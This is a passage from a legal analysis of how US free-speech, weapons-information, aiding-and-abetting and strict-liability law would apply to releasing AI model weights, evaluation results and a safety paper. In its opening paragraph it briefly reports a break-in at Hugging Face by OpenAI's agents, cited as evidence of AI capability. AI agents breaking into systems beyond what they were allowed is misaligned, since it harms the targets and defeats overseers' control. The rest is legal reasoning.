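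Mark and Scher regard a ban on publishing classified AI research as a classic prior restraint. Even if a paper were classified, the government would have to convince a court that publishing it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In September 2025 they wrote that nobody had demonstrated that AI could cause such damage. Officials now have more evidence to show a judge, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Those incidents are evidence of what AI systems can do, but not of what would happen if a particular paper were published.

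They think a court would be more likely to accept a requirement that models be approved before release, which they call an administrative prior restraint. They argue that safety tests are mainly meant to prevent dangerous conduct, not to censor what a model says. They concede that a test for weapons instructions has to examine text, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. For that situation, they cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups and did not require proof of an imminent attack. The comparison is imperfect because the ban applied to help given to particular groups, while the company in release A would offer its model to everyone.

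Both policies would need new legislation, and Mark and Scher worry that the rules could arrive too late. By their account, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant draft rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90:

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days, or about eight months

That period excludes the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments, but it is still longer than the lag AISI measured between closed and open models on cyber tasks. A rule written for one generation of models might therefore take effect when the next was already available. Congress could shorten the process, and agencies can sometimes skip the comment period in an emergency.

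### What evidence would be enough

Suppose officials order the company in release A not to post its weights, and a court accepts that the weights are speech. The court might still apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Second Circuit did in *Corley*, the DVD case. If it applied the full rule against prior restraint, the result would depend on how closely the evidence linked the upload to a particular disaster.

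| What officials can prove | Under Stewart's test | Under Warren's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model took over a simulated network that nobody was defending | Order fails | Order probably fails |
| The model would save attackers months of work on shutting down a power grid | Order probably fails | Order might survive |
| The model can exploit an unrepaired flaw in hospital equipment, a known group is ready to use it, and a repair is three weeks away | Order might survive for three weeks | Order probably survives |

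The hospital example is the closest to the troopship. Officials can identify the victims, the attackers and the period of danger, and the order can end when the danger does. Officials would still have to explain why the hospitals could not protect themselves sooner, for example by disconnecting the equipment.

The power-grid example is more typical of the evidence that AI testing produces, because evaluators often measure how much a model helps an attacker. Warren relied on a similar argument about time, but his case involved a weapon that could destroy cities. A judge might accept that argument for a model that gave real help with a pandemic pathogen, but it would be much less persuasive for a model that made ordinary hacking faster.

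Officials would also have to give a court more justification than they published for the June 2026 order against Anthropic. They might show a judge secret evidence, as the government did in the *Progressive* case. But the company needs to be able to answer that evidence, so at least its lawyers and technical experts should see it.

### If similar weights are already public

An order is much harder to justify if attackers can already download an equally capable model. Stopping the new release would not prevent an attack, so officials would struggle to argue that the release would directly cause one. Justice White similarly doubted in the Pentagon Papers case that an order could prevent much of the damage, because many unauthorised people already had access to the documents.

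Officials could reply by citing Warren's June ruling, in which he did not think that scattered hints about a bomb were equivalent to a complete and accurate description. That reasoning would help the government if the public models could perform only some steps of an attack while release A could perform all of them, but not much if a rival's model could also perform every step. Warren doubted the *Sentinel* articles partly because they were speculative, but anyone can download a model and test whether it works.

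The company should therefore run the same tests on its own model and the best public ones, under the same conditions. Similar average scores are not enough, because the new model might succeed at the one dangerous task that the others fail. The cost of an attack also matters. If a public model can break into a network for $5,000 and the new one can do it for $50, officials could argue that releasing the new one would let many more criminals do it.

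If the company's own weights leak, officials could compare the leak to the Los Alamos mistake and argue that the weights are not legally public. That argument is strongest while only a few people have copies. Once strangers are reposting the weights on several sites, the situation is more like the one after the *Press Connection* letter, when the government gave up its case. A judge would then have little reason to keep blocking publication by the company, the one party everybody could identify.

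### Orders against the report and the safety paper

An order against publishing the success rates in release B would almost certainly fail, because a hint about which model to choose is far from causing a certain and immediate disaster. An order like the one in the *Progressive* case could also do harm, because it might prevent the evaluator from confirming or correcting other people's claims about the model, just as Knoll could not comment on Manning's article.

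If a test task contains a working attack on a flaw that nobody has repaired, a court might allow a short order blocking publication of that task until a repair is ready. The evaluator can make the order unnecessary by withholding the task until then. Test questions on nuclear topics carry the greatest risk of an order, because the government could use the Atomic Energy Act and cite a case with very similar facts.

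Officials would also struggle to stop the paper in release C, because anyone misusing the method would still have to obtain a capable model and retrain it. The government might instead ask the group to delete a few details, as it asked *The Progressive* to do. Warren thought the magazine could make its political argument without the technical passages, but other researchers need the details in a scientific paper to check whether the method works.

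A court is more likely to block publication of the group's list of dangerous topics than of its method. A judge might accept that a well-organised collection of facts about pathogens could save an attacker time, even if each fact was already public. The group could publish the method with a harmless sample list and give the full list only to researchers it trusts, after checking whether export rules allow it to share an unpublished list with foreign colleagues.

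## Testing an offence of spreading dangerous information

If officials fail to stop a publication, prosecutors may still charge the publisher. They would not face the presumption against prior restraint, but they would have to prove each element of an offence to a jury, and the First Amendment limits which offences Congress can create. Congress created the closest American model in 1999, an offence of spreading information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction.

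### The two branches of section 842(p)

Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code applies to anyone who teaches or demonstrates how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device such as a grenade, or a weapon of mass destruction. It also applies to anyone who distributes information "pertaining to, in whole or in part," the manufacture or use of one. Weapons of mass destruction include chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not software for attacking computers. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

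The speaker must also either intend someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence (the intent branch) or know that a particular recipient intends to use it that way (the knowledge branch). A chemist who posts instructions online hoping that some reader will bomb a courthouse falls under the intent branch. If she wants no bombing but gives the same instructions to a man who has just told her he plans one, she falls under the knowledge branch.

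A federal crime of violence generally involves physical force against people or property, as murder and arson do. Stealing data from a company's network would not normally count as one.

An older law, section 231(a)(1), covers more subjects. It punishes teaching any "technique capable of causing injury or death to persons" for use in a civil disorder. A method of disabling hospital computers could conceivably qualify. But a civil disorder requires violence by a group of at least three people, and someone who posts a file for strangers probably does not "teach" them anything.

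### Why the 1997 study split the offence in two

After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed punishing anyone who distributed bomb-making information and "intends or knows" that it will likely be used for a crime. Congress dropped the proposal from its 1996 antiterrorism act and asked the Attorney General for a study instead.

The Department of Justice (1997) found that anyone could easily get bomb-making instructions from reference books, underground publishers and the internet. It also found that prosecutors usually had no charge to bring against someone who gave out instructions knowing what the recipient planned but not sharing the aim.

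The department supported a new offence but thought Feinstein's wording too broad, because a court might apply it to a publisher who knew only that some unidentified reader would probably misuse the information. That describes nearly everyone who publishes on the subject, including people who edit encyclopaedias or write demolition manuals. It also describes the company in release A.

The department therefore proposed separate branches for intent and knowledge, and limited the knowledge branch to a "particular person". A publisher who learned of one reader's plan would have to refuse that reader but could keep selling to everyone else. The department also considered punishing anyone with "reasonable cause to believe" that a recipient would commit a crime. It warned that this version was more likely to be unconstitutional, because publishers might withdraw lawful material if a few people in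 their audience seemed suspicious.

Congress adopted most of the draft in 1999 but narrowed it to federal crimes of violence. The department's version would have covered any federal offence and many state ones.

### Why the knowledge branch seldom fits a public upload

The main case on the knowledge branch concerns Christopher Arthur, who sold manuals and training on resisting a "tyrannical government". In 2020 the FBI searched the home of one of his customers and found six of the manuals and fourteen live bombs identical to ones described in the manuals. The FBI then sent Arthur an informant, who said that federal agents had visited his house and that he wanted to be ready when they came back. Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to defend the house with explosives.

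Prosecutors based the section 842(p) charge on that lesson, not on the manuals, which had apparently helped a real customer build bombs. A jury convicted Arthur, and he received 20 years on that count and 25 in total.

Arthur's lawyers argued in the *USA v. Arthur Opening Brief* (2025) that the law "goes far past punishing incitement" and is invalid for everyone. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument 2–1. Judge Agee (2025), in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, held that the law mainly covers "speech integral to criminal conduct", a category that includes solicitation and extortion and that the First Amendment does not protect. He reasoned that the recipient would lack the means to commit the crime without the teaching.

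Judge Gregory, dissenting, pointed out that the 1997 study had found such instructions to be widely available. He also objected that solicitation and extortion require the speaker to intend a crime, whereas the knowledge branch depends on the listener's intention. His first point weakens Agee's reasoning as applied to ordinary bomb recipes. It would weaken that reasoning less in the case of a model that gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere.

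Agee's opinion still helps anyone who publishes to the whole world. He wrote in a footnote that the knowledge branch seems to require teaching directed at specified people, not information "just sent out into the ether". The court did not have to decide that point, so later judges can disagree, but the offence's wording supports him because the speaker must know that "such person" has a criminal plan.

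The speaker must also know, when sharing the information, that a recipient intends to use it for a violent crime. In Agee's example, someone sends a book on bomb-making to ten people, and one of them later announces that he will use it for such a crime. The sender is not guilty because the teaching was over before the sender learned of the plan.

A download page is a harder case because it delivers a new copy to every visitor. If a registered user tells a developer on Monday that he plans to build a weapon with its model, and downloads the model on Tuesday, a prosecutor could argue that the developer distributed it to him knowing his plan. The developer should block and report that user. If courts follow the 1997 study, the developer would not have to close the page to everyone else.

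A developer that approves each downloader is more exposed to liability than one that allows anonymous downloads, because it deals with identifiable people and reads what they say about themselves. Gregory warned that courts sometimes treat a defendant who ignored suspicious signs as having known the truth. This risk gives developers a bad incentive to ask downloaders fewer questions.

### Prosecutions under the intent branch

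The intent branch can cover publication to strangers, because the prosecution does not have to identify a recipient. In August 2003 the animal-rights activist Rodney Coronado gave a talk in San Diego, the day after an arson attack there caused an estimated $50 million of damage. Someone in the audience asked about a device he had used in an earlier arson, and he described how he made it. Prosecutors charged him in 2006.

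In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, Judge Miller upheld the intent branch because it punishes teaching only when the teacher specifically intends a violent crime. He did not decide whether it could lawfully apply to Coronado's talk. A jury failed to agree on a verdict in 2007, and Coronado later pleaded guilty.

Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website that hosted bomb-making instructions, pleaded guilty under the same branch and was sentenced to a year in prison in 2003. Because he pleaded guilty, no court tested the charge against a website.

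More recently, prosecutors have used the offence alongside others. In 2024 the Department of Justice announced an indictment of two alleged leaders of Terrorgram, a white supremacist network. Two of the 15 counts concerned bomb-making instructions, while others alleged that the leaders had solicited hate crimes and the murder of federal officials. Messages that call for murder are strong evidence of why someone also posted instructions, but an AI developer's release notes would rarely contain anything similar.

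The 1997 study called general publication the difficult case for the intent branch. A publisher who hopes to help unknown criminals is not working with any of them, and the same text is just as dangerous when someone publishes it for good reasons. The department still concluded that Congress could punish such a publisher if prosecutors proved that purpose beyond reasonable doubt. Showing that crime was a foreseeable result would not be enough.

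### Which free-speech rulings concern instructions

Publishers and prosecutors are likely to cite four rulings, but only one of them is about instructions.

| Ruling | What the speaker did | State of mind in issue | About instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) | Advocated violence | Intention to produce imminent lawbreaking | No |
| *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) | Sold a murder manual | Intention to help criminals, which the publisher conceded | Yes |
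| *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) | Broadcast a true recording that someone else had made illegally | Knowledge, or reason to know, that the recording was illegal | No |
| *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) | Sent threatening messages | Recklessness about how threatening they were | No |

In *Brandenburg*, the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader under a law against advocating violence. It held that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A publisher might argue that a model or a paper can hardly cause an imminent crime, since any attacker would need time to use it.

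The argument fails when a speaker deliberately gives criminals practical help. As the Department of Justice observed, someone who teaches tax fraud in October can be guilty of aiding a false return filed the next April. The imminence rule protects political argument, whose link to any crime is usually remote. Both Miller and Agee declined to apply that rule to section 842(p).

*Rice* arose after James Perry, a contract killer who had prepared with a book called *Hit Man*, murdered three people in 1993, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (2013). The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding the murders. To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and had known they would. It also said it was selling to crime writers, police officers and people who merely fantasised about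 crime.

The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Fourth Circuit reinstated it. According to IRIS Merlin, the First Amendment does not prevent liability where a publisher has the specific purpose of assisting crime, even if it writes for a mass audience. The Supreme Court refused to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998 (SPLC's *Murder By the Book*), and Paladin settled before trial.

Few publishers would make Paladin's concession, so prosecutors would have to prove what Paladin admitted. The court indicated that they might do this by pointing to a work's narrow focus. In the passage reproduced in Frissell's *RICE v PALADIN ENTERPRISES* (1997), it found *Hit Man* so narrowly focused that it was "effectively targeted exclusively to criminals". A general-purpose model is almost the opposite. The court also accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes prevent liability for "mere foreseeability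 or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. This is probably the part of *Rice* most useful to the company in release A.

*Bartnicki* protects people who publish true information on matters of public concern. During a dispute over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, an unknown person secretly recorded a phone call between two union officials, and a radio host broadcast the recording. The Supreme Court held that the host was not liable, because he had taken no part in the illegal recording and the call was about a matter of public concern.

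An evaluator that received a laboratory's leaked test results could rely on *Bartnicki* to publish them, provided it had not helped the leaker break the law. The ruling is less useful to someone publishing working instructions. The harm in *Bartnicki* was a loss of privacy, not the danger that listeners would use what they heard. A judge might also think that the public can debate a weapon without knowing how to build it.

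The 1997 study drew on similar earlier rulings to argue that Congress could not ban general publication of facts already in the public domain. That protection does not cover deliberately helping a particular criminal. An architecture professor may show students the plans of a bank, but a man who gives the same plans to robbers can be guilty of aiding them, even if he copied the plans from a textbook.

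*Counterman* is relevant to any offence of reckless publication. Billy Counterman sent a singer hundreds of unwelcome messages, and Colorado convicted him without proving that he understood how threatening they were. The Supreme Court required proof that he had at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the messages would seem to threaten violence. It wanted to leave a margin for error so that fear of prosecution would not deter lawful speech.

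*Counterman* set recklessness as the minimum for punishing threats, which the First Amendment does not protect. It does not show that recklessness is enough for an offence of publishing factual information, which usually is protected. The justices also noted that incitement requires more than recklessness. Gregory used *Counterman* to argue that even the knowledge branch would silence too many careful speakers, and an offence of recklessness would silence more. According to the 1997 study, courts had consistently refused to hold publishers liable for foreseeable misuse of how-to information. An offence of recklessly publishing a safety paper would therefore probably fail, though the same offence might survive for weights if a court decided that weights are not speech.

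### Are weights information about a weapon?

Section 842(p) covers distributing "information". A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon even though its weights contain no such explanation as text, and neither Agee nor Miller had to consider a file that people cannot read.

A prosecutor would compare the weights with a compressed manual, which is unreadable until a program opens it but is plainly information. The law also covers distribution "by any means", and the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* notes that Congress was thinking mainly of the internet when it debated the provision.

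A model composes its answer after the download, when a user asks a question, whereas a compressed manual always opens into the same text, which its author chose. The model's answer may be wrong, may change each time, and may be one the developer has never seen. Releasing such a model is closer to training a chemist than to handing out a recipe. Courts also resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, which would help the developer.

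The result might depend on the model. If a developer trained it on a weapons manual and it repeats long passages word for word, the weights work much like a copy of the manual. If the developer filtered out such material and the model pieces together an answer from general chemistry, the comparison with a compressed file is much weaker.

A broad reading of "information" would also cover nearly every capable model, since almost all of them can generate some information about explosives. Only the developer's state of mind would then separate a crime from an ordinary release. Under section 842(p), that risk would be tolerable for developers because intent and knowledge are hard to prove. The legal risk would be much greater if Congress used the same word in an offence that required only recklessness.

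### How the publisher's purpose affects the three releases

Release A is mostly outside section 842(p), because hacking software is not one of the listed weapons and most hacking is not a crime of violence. A prosecutor would have to show that the model also provided information about a listed weapon. But Congress could extend the law to tools for attacking networks, and the company's purpose would then be decisive.

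If the company says it is releasing the model to help defenders find flaws, prosecutors would need evidence that this is false. Its safety tests would show that it knew what the model could do, but not that it knew what any particular downloader planned. If it says that anyone may have the model and that it does not care what they do with it, that shows indifference rather than intention. If it advertises the model to extortion gangs and takes a share of their profits, a jury could infer the intention that Paladin conceded.

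A disclaimer offers limited protection. One of Arthur's manuals told readers that he did not advocate hurting the innocent, but he was convicted because of what he later taught one man in person. Developers should be just as careful in private. An engineer who helps a user set up the model after the user describes a planned attack faces much greater legal risk than the company that posted the weights.

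The success rates in release B contain almost no information about how to make or use a weapon, so the evaluator can publish them even if it is hostile to the company it tested. Test tasks on pathogens or explosives, however, may count as information "in part" about a weapon. The evaluator can lawfully publish them so that other scientists can repeat the test, but publishing them with a message urging readers to attack a laboratory could be a crime under the intent branch.

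The paper and code in release C have an obvious protective purpose, and a warning that others could reverse the method does not change that purpose. The group's list of dangerous topics needs more care. Giving the list only to selected researchers reduces the risk of misuse, but it also means the group knows who receives it. If an applicant's messages suggest a violent plan, the group should refuse the request, because sending the list could bring the group within the knowledge branch of the offence.

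## Testing a clause on aiding or facilitating harm

If a publisher helped someone commit an ordinary crime, such as breaking into a hospital's network, prosecutors can use the general American law on aiding and do not need a special offence of spreading dangerous information. They usually have to prove that the publisher wanted the crime to succeed, and few publishers want that. Legislators could make liability much wider by punishing anyone who facilitates harm or is reckless about it. One proposal would make developers liable for some disasters without proof of fault.

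### What prosecutors must prove

Under section 2 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. An engineer who aided an attack on a hospital could therefore receive as long a sentence as the attacker.

The prosecution must prove that somebody committed the crime, that the defendant did something to further it, and that the defendant intended to help it succeed. The police need not have caught the attacker. If a man downloads the model from release A, plans an attack and then loses interest, the company has not aided a crime. Under section 842(p), by contrast, spreading the information is itself the crime.

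Intent is usually the hardest element to prove. In 1938 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person who aids a crime must take part in it "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and the Supreme Court still uses his test. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Court held that someone who actively joins a crime, knowing in advance what it involves, has the necessary intent. But it left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the gun. A developer that supplied a model to a known attacker on ordinary terms would be in much the same position as the shop owner.

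### Why knowing about some misuse is usually not enough

The company in release A knows less than the shop owner does, because it cannot tell which downloaders are criminals. The Supreme Court has decided three cases involving similar knowledge since 2023, and the defendants won all of them.

On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that allows damages against anyone who aids a terrorist act by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, had recommended its videos through their algorithms, and had removed too few of them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Thomas wrote that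 the companies had treated ISIS like their billion-plus other users, and that nobody alleged the gunman had used the platforms. He compared the companies to phone providers, which do not aid every drug deal their customers arrange by phone.

Mexico made a similar argument when it sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to drug cartel traffickers. In the Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Kagan had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified the dealers or any particular sale, and the manufacturers sold through distributors, on the same terms for everybody. She wrote for a unanimous Court that an ordinary merchant does not become liable for customers' crimes just by knowing that some of them will misuse his goods.

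Kagan's ruling is the most useful of the three to a publisher facing criminal charges, because she was applying section 2 itself. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over other people's crimes, and Mexico tried to get around it by showing that the manufacturers had aided federal gun offences. Her reasoning also helps a developer that prosecutors accuse of leaving out safeguards. Mexico complained that the manufacturers had not used serial numbers that criminals could not remove, and Kagan held that failing to improve the design did not amount to joining in a crime. The company in release A could make the same argument about its failure to filter hacking data out of the model's training.

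Of these defendants, Cox, an internet provider, had the most specific knowledge. Over about two years, record companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to copy music illegally. By the record companies' count, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy in that period, but hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not liable.

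Seven justices in *Cox* held that a provider is liable for customers' copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, with no substantial lawful use. Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older test that combined knowledge of the infringement with a material contribution to it. *Cox* is a copyright case, so a criminal court need not adopt its categories. The company in release A could still cite it to argue that its model has a substantial lawful use, since defenders can use the model to find security flaws and repair them.

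### The exception for dangerous goods

Prosecutors would reply that a model able to take over a network is far more dangerous than an internet connection. In *Taamneh*, Thomas accepted that some goods might be so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group would count as aiding a foreseeable attack. He added that weaker proof of a guilty mind might be enough when the help is more direct and substantial. Justice Jackson stressed that the decision was narrow and that different facts might produce a different result.

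But Thomas was describing a seller that deals with the group, and he cited a case in which the seller knew its customer very well. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor, John Tate, at least 5,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was therefore buying at least 300 times the normal amount:

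Tate: 5,000 tablets × ½ grain × 12 months = 30,000 grains a year

Average physician: 400 tablets × ¼ grain = 100 grains a year

The pharmacy gave Tate special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after the federal narcotics bureau warned it that lawbreaking doctors were getting drugs from it. The Court upheld its conviction. In the Mexican case, Kagan emphasised that the pharmacy had done more than sell to Tate as it would to anyone else.

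The exception for dangerous goods would therefore be a weak basis for prosecuting a company that posts weights publicly. It is a better basis for prosecuting one that privately supplies a powerful hacking model to a customer it knows to be an extortion gang, even if nobody at the company advocates extortion.

### When helping a group is a crime whatever the helper wants

Congress has already dropped the intent requirement for one kind of help. The material-support law makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign organisation that the Secretary of State has designated as terrorist. The definition, which appears in the Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), covers "tangible or intangible" property, training and "expert advice or assistance". The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result.

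The Humanitarian Law Project, an American charity, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a designated terrorist group, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. It argued that the First Amendment protected this teaching. The Court upheld the law six to three. JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds law criminalizing material support for terror organizations* (2010) reported that prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant meant to further a group's illegal activities. They need only prove that the defendant knew of the group's designation or its terrorism. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help frees a group's other resources for violence and makes the group look more legitimate. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have required proof that the defendant knew or intended that the help would further terrorism.

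This ruling is the best precedent for a tougher law on helping attackers, because if the government may forbid teaching peaceful negotiation, it can surely forbid teaching the use of a hacking model. But Roberts upheld the ban only for speech "to, under the direction of, or in coordination with" groups that the speaker knows to be terrorist, in the passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The charity could still write whatever it liked about the PKK, and PKK members could read it. Roberts also left later applications of the law to speech undecided, and did not suggest that Congress could impose the same ban on help to American groups.

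A company that posts weights for everyone is not addressing a designated group or working with it, even if one of its members downloads a copy. Prosecutors might argue that weights are intangible property, so the limit on speech does not matter. They would still have to prove that the company knew it was providing the weights to that group, which would be very difficult if the download was anonymous.

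The risk is much greater when an engineer knowingly gives a designated group personal help. If the group's technical officer asks how to install the model and the engineer explains, that could be a crime even if the group only wants to translate its press releases. Congress could probably extend this approach to designated foreign hacking groups, but the ruling gives little support for banning a publication because such a group might read it.

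### How a court might narrow the word "facilitate"

A statute that punished anyone who "facilitates" an AI-enabled attack might look much broader than section 2. American courts sometimes give such words a narrower meaning to avoid striking down a law, as the Supreme Court did in *United States v. Hansen* (2023).

Helaman Hansen falsely told noncitizens that they could become U.S. citizens if an American adult adopted them. More than 450 people paid him a total of nearly $2 million. Prosecutors charged him under a law against anyone who "encourages or induces" a noncitizen to enter or live in the United States while knowing or recklessly disregarding that this would be illegal. Hansen's conduct was plainly fraudulent, but the Ninth Circuit held the law invalid for everyone. In their ordinary sense, its words could apply to a woman who tells her undocumented brother that he should stay.

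The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice Barrett read "encourages or induces" as specialised legal terms for soliciting or facilitating an illegal act. Both require the speaker to intend that a particular illegal act take place. On that reading, the law would not cover the sister's remark if she was only expressing a general wish. Justice Jackson, dissenting, objected that Congress had once included words closer to Barrett's meaning and had removed them.

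Barrett treated facilitation as another name for aiding and abetting. A developer charged under a statute that said only "facilitate" could therefore argue that prosecutors must prove intent. That argument would fail if the statute defined the word more broadly or expressly covered recklessness, as the facilitation offence in the British superintelligence bill does. Even where the argument works, a court may not adopt it until a researcher has been charged, and many researchers would prefer not to publish rather than take that risk.

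### Broader ways to draft the clause

Small changes of wording can matter a great deal to the company in release A.

| Wording | State of mind required | Is a public upload covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding a crime | Intention to help it succeed | Almost never |
| Facilitating a crime, believing that the help will probably reach a criminal | Belief about the recipient | Depends on whether the recipient must be a particular person |
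| Recklessly facilitating harm | Awareness of a substantial and unreasonable risk | Often a question for the jury |
| Contributing to harm | None stated | Possibly, if the model made a difference |
| Strict civil liability | None | Yes, if the harm meets the statute's conditions |

New York already has an offence like the one in the second row. It covers a person who provides the means or opportunity for a crime, believing that he is probably helping someone who intends to commit it. The offence works well for a man who lends a ladder to a neighbour he suspects of planning a burglary, but it is hard to apply to someone who publishes to a large audience.

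Suppose people download a model three million times a month, and one download in 100,000 leads to an attack. That is 30 attacks a month, so the company that released the model can be almost certain that it is helping somebody commit a crime, even though each download has a 99.999% chance of being harmless. The company is probably guilty if the statute covers knowledge about the audience as a whole, but not if it requires knowledge about a particular person, as the Department of Justice recommended for bomb-making information in 1997. A drafter who wants to protect general publication should therefore specify a particular recipient.

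A recklessness standard has a similar problem of scale, but it lets the company argue that the risk was justified. A jury could consider how much the model helped defenders, what safeguards the company used and whether attackers already had something as good. This is fairer than ignoring the benefits, but the company would not find out until the end of a trial whether the jury agreed.

"Contributes to" might be the riskiest phrase for publishers because it describes only a causal connection. Many people contribute to a cyberattack in that sense, including the people who designed the programming language the attacker used. American courts usually require some guilty state of mind even when a criminal statute does not mention one, but they would have to guess which state of mind Congress meant.

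### Liability without fault

A civil law can impose liability regardless of the developer's state of mind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a 2026 model bill for state legislatures, would treat developing and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts have traditionally treated blasting with explosives. Victims could recover damages without showing that the developer was careless.

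The bill would apply to developers that had used more than 10^26 computational operations in a training run, though each state could choose a different figure. A disaster would count as catastrophic if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

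The infrastructure category has no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, so an attack that shut down one regional hospital group might qualify even if nobody died.

A special clause would make a developer that releases weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release, including those involving models that other people derived from the original. For weights posted in January 2027, that period would end in January 2032. The bill's general clause has neither the time limit nor the words "reasonably foreseeable". A court would probably apply the special clause to open weights, but a victim of an attack in the sixth year could argue that the general clause still covers the developer. The sponsors of any state version should specify in the text whether it does.

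Frontier developers who contributed to the same catastrophe would be jointly liable. Suppose an attack causes $1.5 billion in damage, and a court attributes 60% of it to the company that trained the model and 40% to another frontier developer that improved it. If the second developer is bankrupt, the victims can collect the full $1.5 billion from the first, including the $600 million attributed to the second.

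The main argument for a strict liability law is about incentives. A company has little reason to reduce the harm that a profitable activity causes other people, but tort law can change that by making the company pay, as the Harvard Law Review argues in its comment *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). The argument is particularly strong for open weights. Under the law of aiding, a company is safer if it knows less about its users, so posting a model and having no further involvement can carry less legal risk than running a hosted service that receives detailed reports of abuse. Strict liability would remove that advantage and make the developer consider the cost before an upload it can't reverse.

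However, the incentive may not work as intended. A developer that gives a model away earns nothing from the release to pay for insurance, so it might withhold a model whose public benefits exceed its risks. A small company could not pay a $1 billion judgment, so it might ignore the threat of one. If weights count as speech, a developer could also object on constitutional grounds. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault even for false and defamatory statements, and the developer would argue that accurate technical information deserves at least as much protection.

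Even without a new law, the rulings on aiding do not protect AI companies from every civil claim. The gun makers won partly because Congress had barred ordinary negligence suits against them, and it has not done the same for AI developers. A hospital could sue the company in release A for negligence, claiming that it posted the model without reasonable tests or safeguards. The hospital would have to persuade a court that the company owed it a duty of care and should be liable for damage that a criminal chose to inflict. Both would be hard to establish, but the hospital would not have to prove that the company wanted the attack.

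### Where liability begins for release A

If the company posts its weights for everyone, with ordinary instructions and no contact with any attacker, it has probably not aided a crime. The result could change if it had trained the model only to lock victims' files and demand payment, because a jury could infer intent from such a product, as it could from advertising aimed at criminals.

Now suppose a user tells an engineer at the company that he is inside a hospital's network and that the model keeps failing to encrypt the backup files. The engineer tells him how to fix the problem, and the attack succeeds. Criminal liability most clearly begins here. The engineer knows about a specific crime and has given the attacker help that other users did not receive, so a jury could easily find that he intended the attack to succeed. The company might be liable too, since American law often holds employers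 responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the employer's benefit.

The engineer's civil liability might extend beyond the encrypted files. In *Taamneh*, Thomas discussed Linda Hamilton, who kept accounts for her partner's burglary business and helped him sell what he stole. When he killed a man during a break-in, a court held her liable for the death, although she knew nothing about the killing, because violence was a foreseeable risk of burglary. A patient's family could argue that deaths are a foreseeable risk of disabling a hospital's computers.

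The company's position is less certain if it gives nobody special help but leaves the weights online after learning of misuse. Reports that unnamed people have used the model in attacks are much like the notices that Cox received. The law of aiding seldom punishes a failure to act unless the defendant had a separate duty to act, and Thomas found no general duty for communication companies to cut off criminal customers. Taking down the page might stop new attackers, but the company could not identify them from the reports.

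A specific warning would put the company at greater legal risk. Suppose the hospital tells the company that a particular applicant belongs to the gang attacking the hospital's network, and the company approves his download the next day. Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion in *Cox*, which Justice Jackson joined, would help prosecutors here. She wrote that courts can sometimes infer intent when a person knows that harm is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway, and she gave the example of handing a gun to someone who will definitely shoot. The company would know whom it was supplying, whereas Cox, in her view, escaped liability because the notices it received identified a connection, such as a household's, and not the person using it.

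Only two justices took that approach in a civil case, and *Rosemond* left the question open for crimes, so a conviction would be uncertain. The company should still refuse the applicant and keep a record of what it did.

A hosting site is in a similar position to the company. It is fairly safe if it lists models by popularity or lets users search for them, because the recommendation systems in *Taamneh* also treated all content alike. It would take a greater risk if its staff promoted a model they knew a criminal group had built for its attacks.

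### The report and the safety paper

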